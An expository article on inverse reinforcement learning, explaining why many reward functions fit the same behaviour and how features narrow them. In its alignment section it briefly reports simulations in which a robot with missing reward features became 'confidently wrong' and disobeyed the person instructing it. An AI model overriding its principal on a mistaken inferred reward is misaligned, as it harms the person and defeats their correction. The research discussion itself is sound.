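# Feature representations in reward inference: why degenerate reward functions arise without them

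## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reward inference tries to work out what a person wants from what they do or choose. It produces a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Economists have long estimated consumers' preferences this way, and since about 2000 computer scientists have used the same idea to give machines goals that nobody could write down by hand. Behaviour alone rarely determines the reward function, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. Some of them are worthless. For example, a reward function that scores every situation zero fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. The usual remedy is to let the reward depend only on a few measurable properties of a situation, called features.

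Writing a reward function by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple formula will often favour behaviour that nobody wanted. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a different difficulty with driving. We may know what matters to a driver, but it is hard to specify exactly how the driver trades one thing against another. Records of real driving reflect those trade-offs. In the largest published application of reward inference known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), researchers inferred Google Maps travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes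 by 16 to 24%.

### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which a house with two rooms can illustrate. Room 1 is cold and dark, and room 2 is warm and bright. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here is the room the person is in. At each step the person chooses an action, either to stay or to move. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every state and action. In this house, a move always leads to the other room. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function R assigns the number r1 to room 1 and r2 to room 2, and the person receives the current room's reward at every step. In many papers, the reward also depends on the action.

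The discount, written γ, fixes how much the future counts. Let it be 0.9. A reward one step away then counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, a reward two steps away for 0.81, and so on. A policy is a rule saying which action the person takes in each state, or with what probability. The value of a policy is the discounted total of the rewards it brings, averaged over chance where the transitions are uncertain:

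V(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … , starting from s₀ = s.

Staying in room 2 forever has value r2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10·r2. Starting in room 1, moving to room 2 immediately and staying there has value r1 + 9·r2. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value than it from any starting state. To find an optimal policy, we compare actions by their action value Q(s, a), which is the reward now plus γ times the value of acting optimally from the next state.

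An observer now watches the person. The person goes to room 2 and stays there.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas planning computes behaviour from a reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng gave algorithms for it two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the usual formulation, the observer knows the states, actions, transitions and discount but not the reward, and sees either a person's whole policy or a record of the states they visited and the actions they took there.

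Ng and Russell called the central difficulty degeneracy, "the existence of a large set of reward functions" under which the observed policy is optimal. This set is called the feasible set. A degenerate reward is one in the feasible set that reveals nothing useful about what the person wants, such as the zero reward. Some differences between rewards in the set are harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences matter a great deal but stay hidden. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best behaviour under two rewards may differ only in states where the person was never observed. A reward is identifiable when the data determine it up to the harmless differences.

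People also make mistakes. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, a single slip is enough to rule out the true reward. Most work therefore assumes noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose r1 = 0 and r2 = 1. In room 1, moving then has an action value of 9 and staying has 8.1, a gap of 0.9. At β = 0 the person moves half the time. At β = 1 the chance of moving is about 71%, and at β = 5 it is about 99%. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing anything but a best action goes to zero, so each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative. Only the product of β and the rewards enters the formula, so a careless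 person with strong preferences can behave identically to a careful person with weak ones.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive this formula from the idea that people settle for "good enough". They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. The most random distribution that fits this assumption is the exponential one, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Economists derive the same exponential form differently. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. The formula follows if the unseen part has a particular bell-like distribution. A surprising choice is therefore a lapse in the first derivation, but in the second it reflects something the person wanted that the observer could not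 see.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) studies the choice of β through theory and experiments, and reports that overestimating it is particularly harmful to the inferred reward. This is to be expected, since an observer who overestimates how carefully people act will interpret their mistakes as preferences. Richer models of human error exist, but they have their own difficulties.

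Demonstrations are not the only source of evidence. Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward function R by assuming that

P(clip A preferred to clip B) = exp(ΣR over A) / (exp(ΣR over A) + exp(ΣR over B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If r1 = 0 and r2 = 1, a rater should prefer a clip of three steps in room 2 to a clip of three steps in room 1 about 95% of the time. Adding five to both rewards wouldn't change that figure, because it depends only on the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people sometimes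 press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious.

Jeon and colleagues noticed that demonstrations and comparisons are the same kind of evidence, because both record a choice. In a comparison the person chooses between two options on a screen, while in a demonstration they choose from all the courses of action open to them, without seeing a list. Noisy rationality describes both choices. Gleave and Toyer mention that comparisons let the observer ask about situations the person would never have encountered, though they require more work from the person. The reward models used to train chatbots use the same formula. A judge picks the better of two answers, and engineers adjust the model until its scores make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

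### One number per state, or a few weights

So far r1 and r2 have been two separate unknowns. A reward of this kind is a free reward table, which has one entry per state, and each entry can take any value independently of the others. A table for two rooms has two entries and a table for a 100-by-100 grid has 10,000, but a table with an entry for every possible photograph would be too long to write out.

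The alternative is to describe each state by features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as its temperature, or the distance from a car to the nearest pedestrian. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … ,

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists the weights. Someone chooses the features beforehand, and the inference has only to find the weights. Their number does not grow with the number of states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction from 2018, gives the example of storing a car's average speed in place of its location at every time step.

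Jeon and colleagues illustrate reward inference with a small grid that contains a rug. Their reward has three weights, for keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal, so each candidate reward is a point in a three-dimensional space. If a person is shown one path across the rug and one around it, both ending at the goal, and picks the path around, that choice rules out the half of the space in which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the weight on the goal, because both paths end there. A full demonstration rules out more, because the paths the person could have taken include some that never reach the goal.

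In the house example, suppose the features are warmth and brightness, each scored 1 in room 2 and 0 in room 1. With a linear reward, r1 is 0 and r2 is the sum of the weights on warmth and brightness. Values are also weighted sums. Staying in room 2 forever accumulates ten discounted units of each feature, so its value is ten times the sum of the two weights.

If the observer sees the person go to room 2 and stay, a free table supports only the conclusion that r2 is at least as large as r1, assuming strict optimality. Adding a room in another building, which the person has never entered, gives the table a third entry, r3, and the person's behaviour in the first two rooms doesn't constrain it. Under the linear reward, the weights that score the old rooms also score the new one, based on its warmth and brightness. Whatever the observer learned about those weights carries over, provided that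 warmth and brightness were what the person cared about.

A neural network that scores raw images or text falls between a reward based on hand-coded features and a table with a free value for every input. Christiano and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work that assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features, and their video game experiments used no such features. A network like this may have millions of parameters, but unlike the table, it uses the same parameters to score every input. Its design and training determine which inputs it treats as alike, and nobody has listed these similarities.

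### Why the question arose in alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Russell has proposed IRL as a way for such systems, including ones far more capable than any person, to learn human values. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans consider the approach promising but raise a basic worry. An observer can check predictions of behaviour against what people later do, but can't check inferred values this way because nobody observes values directly. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks would predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days but get their values wrong.

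Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then finishing a doctorate on value alignment at Berkeley, connected the worry to features in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked how to choose a prior, meaning the probabilities an observer gives to different reward functions before seeing any behaviour. Hadfield-Menell answered that part of the problem is deciding which reward functions to consider at all. He said that many of the failures researchers fear in theory, and in his view have already seen in practice, "stem from missing features in particular". Choosing a prior therefore partly means choosing features. Filan added that an observer whose prior is off by a factor of two can recover as evidence comes in, but no amount of evidence will lead to a reward function that was never among the candidates. This second problem is called misspecification.

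Hadfield-Menell's example was Facebook, which has features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it. Reward inference that uses only engagement will assign it some weight, and more data will make that weight more precise but still won't account for regret. Someone has to notice the harm, find a way to measure it and build that measurement into the system, and Hadfield-Menell stressed how long each step takes. This diagnosis is based on a researcher's experience rather than a count of failures by cause. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell described simulations, run with Smitha Milli, of a robot that receives repeated instructions from a person. When the robot's reward model included irrelevant features, the robot eventually ruled them out. When relevant features were missing, it could end up "confidently wrong", and in some runs it disobeyed the person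 in the first round.

Three questions follow. What goes wrong when no features constrain the reward? How much of the problem do features fix? And can any careful observer find good features in the world, or does choosing them already require some knowledge of what people value?

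## Proofs that an unrestricted reward fits any behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives a condition that describes every reward that makes an observed policy optimal. Suppose someone walks to the warm room and stays there, and the observer allows a reward table to assign any value to each room. By this condition, the behaviour rules out only half of the possible tables. The remaining tables include those for a person who loves the warm room, one who hates it less than the cold room, and one who does not care which room they are in.

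### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Write the reward as a list R with one entry per state, and let π be a policy that fixes one action in each state. P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, so the entry in row s and column s′ is the chance of going from s to s′ when the person follows π. P_a is the same matrix for someone who takes action a everywhere. The value of a state is its reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the person goes next, so

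V = R + γP_πV, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, and it does the same work as summing the discounted rewards one step at a time.

The next step uses Bellman optimality, which is also where Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, begins the proof. A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves it. In every state, taking some action a once and then returning to π must be worth no more than following π throughout. Both courses start with the same reward R(s), because the reward depends only on the state, so that term cancels. What remains is P_πV ≥ P_aV, and substituting for V gives the Ng–Russell condition:

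(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The inequality must hold in each state separately. Amin and Singh (2016) stress in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the rewards that fit are therefore the solutions of a system of linear inequalities, and that the observer can compute every coefficient from the environment and the policy. Each inequality has zero on its right-hand side, so a reward of zero everywhere turns them all into 0 ≥ 0 and satisfies the system for any policy in any environment.

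In the house, the person is in room 2 after one step, wherever they start, so both rows of P_π are (0, 1). With γ = 0.9, the inverse matrix has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10). These are the coefficients of r1 and r2 in the values worked out earlier, V(1) = r1 + 9·r2 and V(2) = 10·r2.

In room 1 the alternative is to stay, and in room 2 it is to move. In both cases the condition is V(2) ≥ V(1), which reduces to r2 ≥ r1.

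The feasible set is thus half the plane of pairs (r1, r2). It contains (0, 1), a mild liking for the warm room, but also (0, 0), (5, 5) and (−100, −1). The last pair describes someone who finds room 1 a torment and room 2 a nuisance. Watching for longer doesn't shrink the set, since a person who always acts optimally will keep doing the same thing.

Suppose a third room opens off room 2, and the person could go in and come back but never does. Staying in room 2 must then be at least as good as entering room 3. Settling in room 3 is worth 10·r3 and coming straight back is worth r3 + 9·r2. Neither may exceed 10·r2, the value of staying, so r3 ≤ r2, with no lower limit. The observer therefore can't tell whether room 3 is slightly uncomfortable or dangerous. If room 2 were closed, the observer would not know whether to take the person to room 1 or room 3. The reward for the room in another building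 has no upper limit either.

### The kinds of reward that fit

A constant reward, such as zero, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh explain why no method can be expected to recognise real indifference. An indifferent person may act exactly as someone with strong preferences would, so a method guaranteed to recognise indifference would misjudge the person with preferences.

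Ruling out constant rewards by assumption achieves little. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that the zero reward no longer fits if the observer assumes that people take every optimal action at least occasionally, because an action they never take must then be strictly worse. In the house, this changes r2 ≥ r1 to r2 > r1, which (0, 0.000001) still satisfies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This removes differences of scale and excludes the zero reward, but it still allows a reward that gives every state and action the same value, which is just as uninformative.

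Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) report in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the feasible reward that separates the observed policy most widely from the others. In the house example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, such a rule picks (−1, 1), the strongest preference allowed. This gives a single answer, but the behaviour supports (0, 0.1) equally well. The strength of the preference therefore comes from the rule and the limits on the reward.

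If the reward can depend on the action, a reward of 1 for the action the person took in each state and 0 for every other action also fits any behaviour. Following the observed policy then earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so the policy is optimal. Unlike the zero reward, this copying reward makes the observed policy the only optimal one. It predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but it is only a list of what they did. The reward for the observed action has to be the same in every state. If leaving room 1 earned 100 and staying in room 2 earned 1, the best policy would be to keep returning to room 1 in order to leave it again.

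Some other rewards in the feasible set differ from the true reward only in scale and offset. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same number to every state, never changes the optimal policies in any environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). For rewards that depend only on states, they also prove the converse, that two rewards with the same optimal policies in every possible environment differ only by a rescaling and a shift. In practice, if the person can leave the house for good, "outside" must count as a state and receive the added constant too. Otherwise, adding 5 per step only inside the house would give the person a reason to stay there.

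Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add to the reward of each step the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it one step later. Only the starting term remains, so every policy's total from a starting state s₀ falls by Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

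Shaped rewards can still look bizarre. Let the true reward be (0, 1), and set Φ to 0 in room 1 and 20 in room 2. The shaped reward is now 18 for moving into room 2, −1 per step for staying there, and −19 for moving out. Read literally, these rewards describe a person who loves arriving in the warm room but dislikes being in it. The person will still go there and stay, because leaving and returning is worse than staying by exactly the same amount as under the true reward.

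Even more rewards fit the behaviour when there are states the person never visits. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well as the present state and action, which removes even the upper limit on the third room's reward. That reward can be arbitrarily high, provided the penalty for going through the door is large enough to offset it.

### What noise in the behaviour adds

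Real people sometimes choose the worse action, and how often they do so is evidence about their reward. Under noisy rationality with β = 1 and the reward (0, 1), the person chooses room 2 about 71% of the time from either room. A zero reward, like any other constant reward, predicts 50%, so enough observations will rule out all constant rewards.

The copying reward survives in a new form. To see why, it helps to use the version of noisy rationality that Cao and colleagues study, known as maximum causal entropy. Here the person expects to be just as noisy in future as now, and values some randomness for its own sake. The value of a state becomes a softened maximum over the available actions,

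V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·Q(s, a)),

and the chance of an action is exp(β·(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Let β = 1 and take as the reward the logarithm of the observed probabilities, R(s, a) = log π(a | s). Suppose for the moment that all future value is zero. Then Q(s, a) is just log π(a | s). The exponentials of these numbers are the probabilities themselves, which sum to one, and the logarithm of one is zero. The supposition was therefore correct, and the predicted chance of each action is exp(log π(a | s)), which is exactly π(a | s). In the house the copying reward is −0.34 for the usual action in each room and −1.24 for the unusual one.

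The trick also works without the softened maximum, under the more common assumption that the person evaluates actions as if they would behave optimally afterwards. For this case, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a formula that replaces log π(a | s) with log(π(a | s) / max π), where max π is the probability of the most frequent action in that state. The usual action then has a reward of 0 and the unusual one −0.9. The best attainable future is again worth zero everywhere, so the reward reproduces the observed policy.

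Cao and colleagues proved that the copying reward is one member of a family, and they described the whole family. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and for any choice of one number v(s) per state, exactly one reward produces that policy with v as its value function:

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′).

The formula comes from rearranging the choice rule. The logarithm of an action's probability equals β times the difference between Q and V, and Q is the reward plus the discounted future value, so the policy and values together determine the reward. Proving that every v is possible is harder. Cao and colleagues do this by showing that the gap between v and the true value function cannot be positive or negative anywhere.

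Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward table has n·k entries. The policy fixes only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so n entries are left free, one per state. In the house, there are four entries and two observed probabilities, so two entries are free. The rewards below all produce the same 71% behaviour.

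| Choice of v(1), v(2) | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.4, 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| 10, 0 | −0.24 | 9.66 | −0.34 | −10.24 |

The top row is the true reward, in which the person likes the warm room. The middle row is the copying reward. In the bottom row, the person gets most of their satisfaction from walking out of room 1. We cannot tell these three rewards apart, however many more observations we make in this house.

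The theorem requires only that the policy give every action a nonzero probability. For every choice of v, some reward perfectly fits even a person who acts at random or against their own interests. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, the hypothesis that people are noisily rational therefore excludes no such policy. Cao and colleagues add that many IRL methods implicitly assume the person cares only about the present step, which amounts to choosing a constant v.

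### When the observer can recover the reward

The ambiguity comes from confusing what an action brings now with what it leads to later. If the reward depends only on the room, an action brings nothing by itself, and the confusion largely disappears. Staying in room 1 and moving out of it must then have the same reward. Put into the general formula, this requirement gives

0.9 · (v(2) − v(1)) = log(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.9,

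so v(2) exceeds v(1) by 1, and it follows that r2 − r1 = 1. Under strict optimality the observer knew only that r2 was at least r1. The frequency of mistakes now measures the size of the gap, and nothing remains unknown except a constant added to both rooms.

Behaviour can also show that a reward on rooms alone is wrong. The same equation has to hold in room 2, so the chance of staying there must equal the chance of moving there from room 1. If the person moves from room 1 to room 2 71% of the time but leaves room 2 60% of the time, no reward on rooms alone accounts for their behaviour. A reward on actions would, since the person might enjoy the walk. Skalse and colleagues caution that leaving actions out of the reward is a substantive assumption about the person, which may or may not be justified.

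Even a state-only reward can be identified only in some environments. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from the same state. For environments where each action has a certain outcome, Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The result also holds with uncertain outcomes if the actions differ enough in their effects. The two rooms are linked because a person in room 1 can be in either room one step later. But if each step also switched day to night or night to day, whatever the person did, they could choose their room but not the time of day. Their behaviour then couldn't reveal how much they like daylight, so a reward with any bonus for daylight would fit it.

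A deadline can replace the assumption that actions carry no reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the general formula for tasks of fixed length, with a free number for each state at each time, and still describes the problem as ill-posed. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline narrows the possible rewards if the reward stays the same over time. On the last step nothing follows, so the person's choice reflects only immediate reward. One step earlier, their choice also reflects which room they would rather be in at the end. In the two-room house, two steps are enough to fix all four reward entries up to a constant, as long as the observer knows the exact probabilities at each step and the reward left at the end.

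All these results assume that the observer knows the whole policy, the transitions, the discount and β. If β is unknown, the observer can't recover the reward's scale either. Limited data also restore much of the ambiguity that these assumptions remove. Suppose the observer sees the person in room 1 on 20 occasions, and they move every time. By the usual 95% standard, the chance of moving is at least 86%, which puts r2 − r1 above about 2 if β is 1. There is no upper limit, because someone with a preference of 10 and someone with a preference of 1,000 would both be expected to move every time. The rewards of rooms the person hasn't yet entered remain as unconstrained as before.

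Small errors can also grow. Cao and colleagues point out that recovering the reward means solving a system of linear equations, whose solution is stable only if the actions have clearly different effects. If choosing "move" raised the chance of reaching room 2 by only one percentage point, the factor of 0.9 in the equation above would shrink to 0.009. An error of 0.01 in the logarithm of the odds would become an error of more than 1 in the difference between the rooms' values.

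### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse and colleagues group together all rewards that would produce the same data, and define the ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all the rewards in a group lead to the same result in that use. Someone who wants a robot to repeat a task in the same kitchen can tolerate far more ambiguity than someone who wants to know what the cook likes.

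Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two standards for calling rewards equivalent. The looser standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The full order matters when a machine can't find or carry out the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same order in a fixed environment exactly when some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

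S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose the door out of room 1 jams one time in ten. A reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for a jam averages 0.9, as does a reward of 0 for getting through and 9 for a jam. Two people with these rewards will behave identically in this house, although one wants to reach the next room and the other wants the door to jam. Once the door is repaired, the same action is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

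The reward can change much more if only the optimal policies must be preserved. The observer can choose any new state values, then set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve those values exactly and every other action falls short by any positive amount. The optimal policies stay optimal, but the ranking of the others is arbitrary. The following table groups the differences between rewards by where the best policy stays optimal despite them.

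| Change to the true reward | Same environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Same best policy | Same best policy |
| Add a constant to every state | Same best policy | Same best policy |
| Potential shaping | Same best policy | Same best policy if the discount is the same |
| S′-redistribution | Same best policy | May differ |
| New values, same optimal actions | Same best policy | May differ |
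| New rewards in unvisited states, within the limits above | Observed behaviour still optimal | May differ |
| Replace by a constant | Every policy is best | Every policy is best |

Rearranging the formula of Cao and colleagues with β = 1 gives log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) − v(s), where R is the true reward and v the person's true value function. The copying reward, log π(a | s), is therefore the true reward after potential shaping, with the person's own values as the potential. It ranks all policies correctly in the original house, so it works as well as the true reward for a machine that only has to act there.

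The copying reward can fail when the house changes. Potential shaping is safe in any house as long as the bonus depends on the room where the person actually arrives, but the copying reward attaches the bonus to the action, using the transitions of the original house. Suppose the person gets around by pressing buttons marked "stay" and "move", and an electrician swaps the wires. The copying reward is still highest for pressing "move" in room 1, which now keeps the person there, and for pressing "stay" in room 2, which now takes them back to room 1. A machine that maximised this reward would leave the person in room 1, in the cold and dark, for good. With the true reward, it would learn to press the other button.

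Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this type for rewards that depend on the next state. If an action's transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any number, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average value in the new environment. This holds even when the observer has infinite data and knows exactly how noise affects the person's behaviour. It doesn't hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action, because they can't be redistributed among outcomes, but the copying reward shows that such rewards can fail too.

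How much an observer can infer also depends on the type of behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that noisily rational behaviour determines the whole order of policies in the environment where it was observed. Optimal behaviour generally determines only the best policy, and only if the observer sees all the optimal actions, including ties. These results also assume that the observer has the right model of the environment. Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount or transition function can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. There are separate proofs about how far observations in several environments can help, and about what happens when nobody knows how the person turns wants into actions.

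### What comparisons can settle

Comparisons between clips avoid some of these ambiguities because they don't depend on what the person would do next. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of every possible sequence of steps determine the reward of every possible step exactly, provided raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β. This includes the constant, as long as the clips may differ in length. For example, comparing a single step in room 2 with no step at all shows whether r2 is above or below zero, and the frequency of each answer shows by how much. If raters see only complete histories from the start, the comparisons can't detect potential shaping that is equal across all starting states, or rewards for steps that nobody can reach.

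Perfect raters would reveal less than noisy ones, because always picking the better clip shows the order of the clips but not how far apart they are in value. If clip A beats B and B beats C, this doesn't settle whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C, and an action with uncertain results is the same kind of gamble. Noisy ratings reveal the distances because raters make more mistakes when two clips are close in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this conclusion depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The comparisons also give a free table no information about steps that appear in none of the clips.

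## Proofs of what features remove and what they leave

A linear reward has only one unknown weight per feature, so a degenerate reward remains possible only if some choice of weights produces it. With a short list of features, usually no weights produce a reward that copies the person's behaviour action by action. But setting every weight to zero always produces the zero reward, so features alone never rule it out.

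### Which degenerate rewards survive

In the house, let the only feature be warmth, scored 1 in room 2 and 0 in room 1. In room 1, the copying reward must score moving above staying. A weight on warmth gives both actions the same score, because the person is in the same room when they choose. No weight therefore reproduces the copying reward, and the same argument rules out its noisy version, log π(a | s). The copying reward becomes possible again if a feature tracks the person's choices. For example, an observer who adds the feature "what this person usually does here" can write the simple copying reward with a single weight.

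Features also let an observer infer the rewards of unvisited rooms from behaviour in visited ones. The 71% behaviour from the previous section fixes the weight on warmth at 1, so a room half as warm as room 2 has a reward of 0.5, even if nobody has entered it. This works only for features that varied in what the observer saw. If the new room contains a dog and the old ones didn't, the weight on dogs could be anything, and so could the room's reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping and changes in situations that never occur are the only sources of ambiguity in rewards inferred from noisily rational behaviour, even with continuous states and actions, so a useful set of features has to rule out both.

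Features alone do not exclude the zero reward. Under strict optimality, someone who goes to the warm room and stays there reveals only that the weight on warmth is at least zero. The observer could require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which excludes the zero reward when warmth is the only feature. If brightness is also a feature, weights of 0.71 on warmth and −0.71 on brightness meet this requirement and still give both rooms a reward of zero. Ng and Russell's rule of widest separation avoids this by giving each feature a weight of 0.71. Noisy rationality lets the data exclude the zero reward, as it does for a free table.

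Under strict optimality, the zero reward can even be the only one left. Suppose the person walks back and forth between the rooms all day because they enjoy walking. If warmth is the only feature, leaving room 1 implies that room 2 is at least as good, and leaving room 2 implies the reverse, so the weight on warmth must be zero. The observer concludes that the person doesn't care about warmth, when they may like it but like walking more.

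### Counting the unknowns

Consider a larger problem with 100 states and 4 actions. By the earlier count, a free table has 400 entries, a noisily rational policy fixes 300 independent numbers, and 100 dimensions stay free. These are the shaping terms

v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

with any choice of the 100 numbers v(s). Now let the reward be a weighted sum of five features of the state and action. Only five numbers are unknown, and the behaviour supplies 300. If the features are generic, meaning that they don't happen to line up with the shaping terms, nothing remains free. Features with randomly drawn values are generic with probability one. In fact, up to 300 generic features leave nothing free. Each feature beyond that adds one free dimension, and 400 features restore all 100.

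The count depends on the noise in the person's behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that more than the shaping terms can remain free if the person never takes some actions, or if safety limits constrain what they do. The count doesn't apply under strict optimality, because the behaviour then supplies inequalities instead of equations, and even a single weight has a range of possible values.

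Real features are not random, so we need the exact condition. If two sets of weights, w and w′, both fit the same noisily rational behaviour, their rewards must differ by a shaping term. That difference is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights w′ − w. The weights are therefore identifiable exactly when no non-zero set of weights produces a shaping term. (A weighted sum that is zero everywhere counts as a shaping term, with v = 0.) In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for tasks of fixed length. The feasible set with features is the part of the unrestricted feasible set that the features can express. They note that this also holds for any other restriction on the reward, linear or not.

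A constant feature violates the condition. If v(s) = 10 in every state and γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 10 − 9 = 1 everywhere, the same as a feature that always equals 1, so that feature's weight cannot be inferred from behaviour. Several features can also add up to a constant. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, five features recorded which lane the car was in, counting the strip on each side of the road as a lane. Exactly one of the five was 1 at any moment, so adding the same number to all five weights added a constant to the reward. In a task that never ends, this does not change which behaviour is optimal.

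Shehab and colleagues add that if no weighting of the features is constant, it may be possible to recover the reward exactly, including its constant. For example, if warmth is the only feature, room 1 must have a reward of 0 because its warmth is 0. But this value comes from the choice of feature, since the behaviour shows only that room 2's reward is 1 higher than room 1's.

Two sensible features can also combine into a shaping term that isn't constant. Suppose the observer records the warmth of the person's room before and after each action. Warmth before, minus 0.9 times warmth after, is the shaping term with v equal to warmth. The weights (1, 0), (0, 0.9) and (10, −8.1) therefore all predict that the person will choose the warm room 71% of the time. The weights (0, 0.9) give the copying reward again, apart from a constant. All three sets of weights give the same best policy as long as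 the discount is 0.9. With a discount of 0.5, a machine that used (10, −8.1) would stay in the cold room, because entering the warm one would bring an immediate reward of −8.1 and later rewards worth only 1.9.

### An investment example

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. The test applies to two experts who have the same reward but act in environments with different transitions or discounts. With n states and d features, there are 2n + d unknowns, which are the value of each state for each expert and the weight of each feature. The known quantities form a matrix, and the equations have at most one solution if the matrix's rank, the number of independent columns, equals the number of unknowns.

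By their theorem, if the features cannot add up to a constant, a rank of 2n + d is enough to recover the reward exactly. If they can, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n + d − 1.

They tested this on a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest each period. The firm's capital and productivity each have 20 levels, giving 400 states. Productivity changes randomly, and the firm can't influence it. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify a free reward table when part of the state evolves on its own like this. The calculated rank is consistent with this result. For two environments that differ in how much productivity fluctuates, it is 552, below the 799 needed to identify the table up to a constant.

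They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital left after depreciation, and investment. The rank became 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The model's true reward is such a sum by construction, so the example shows what the right features achieve but not how to find them.

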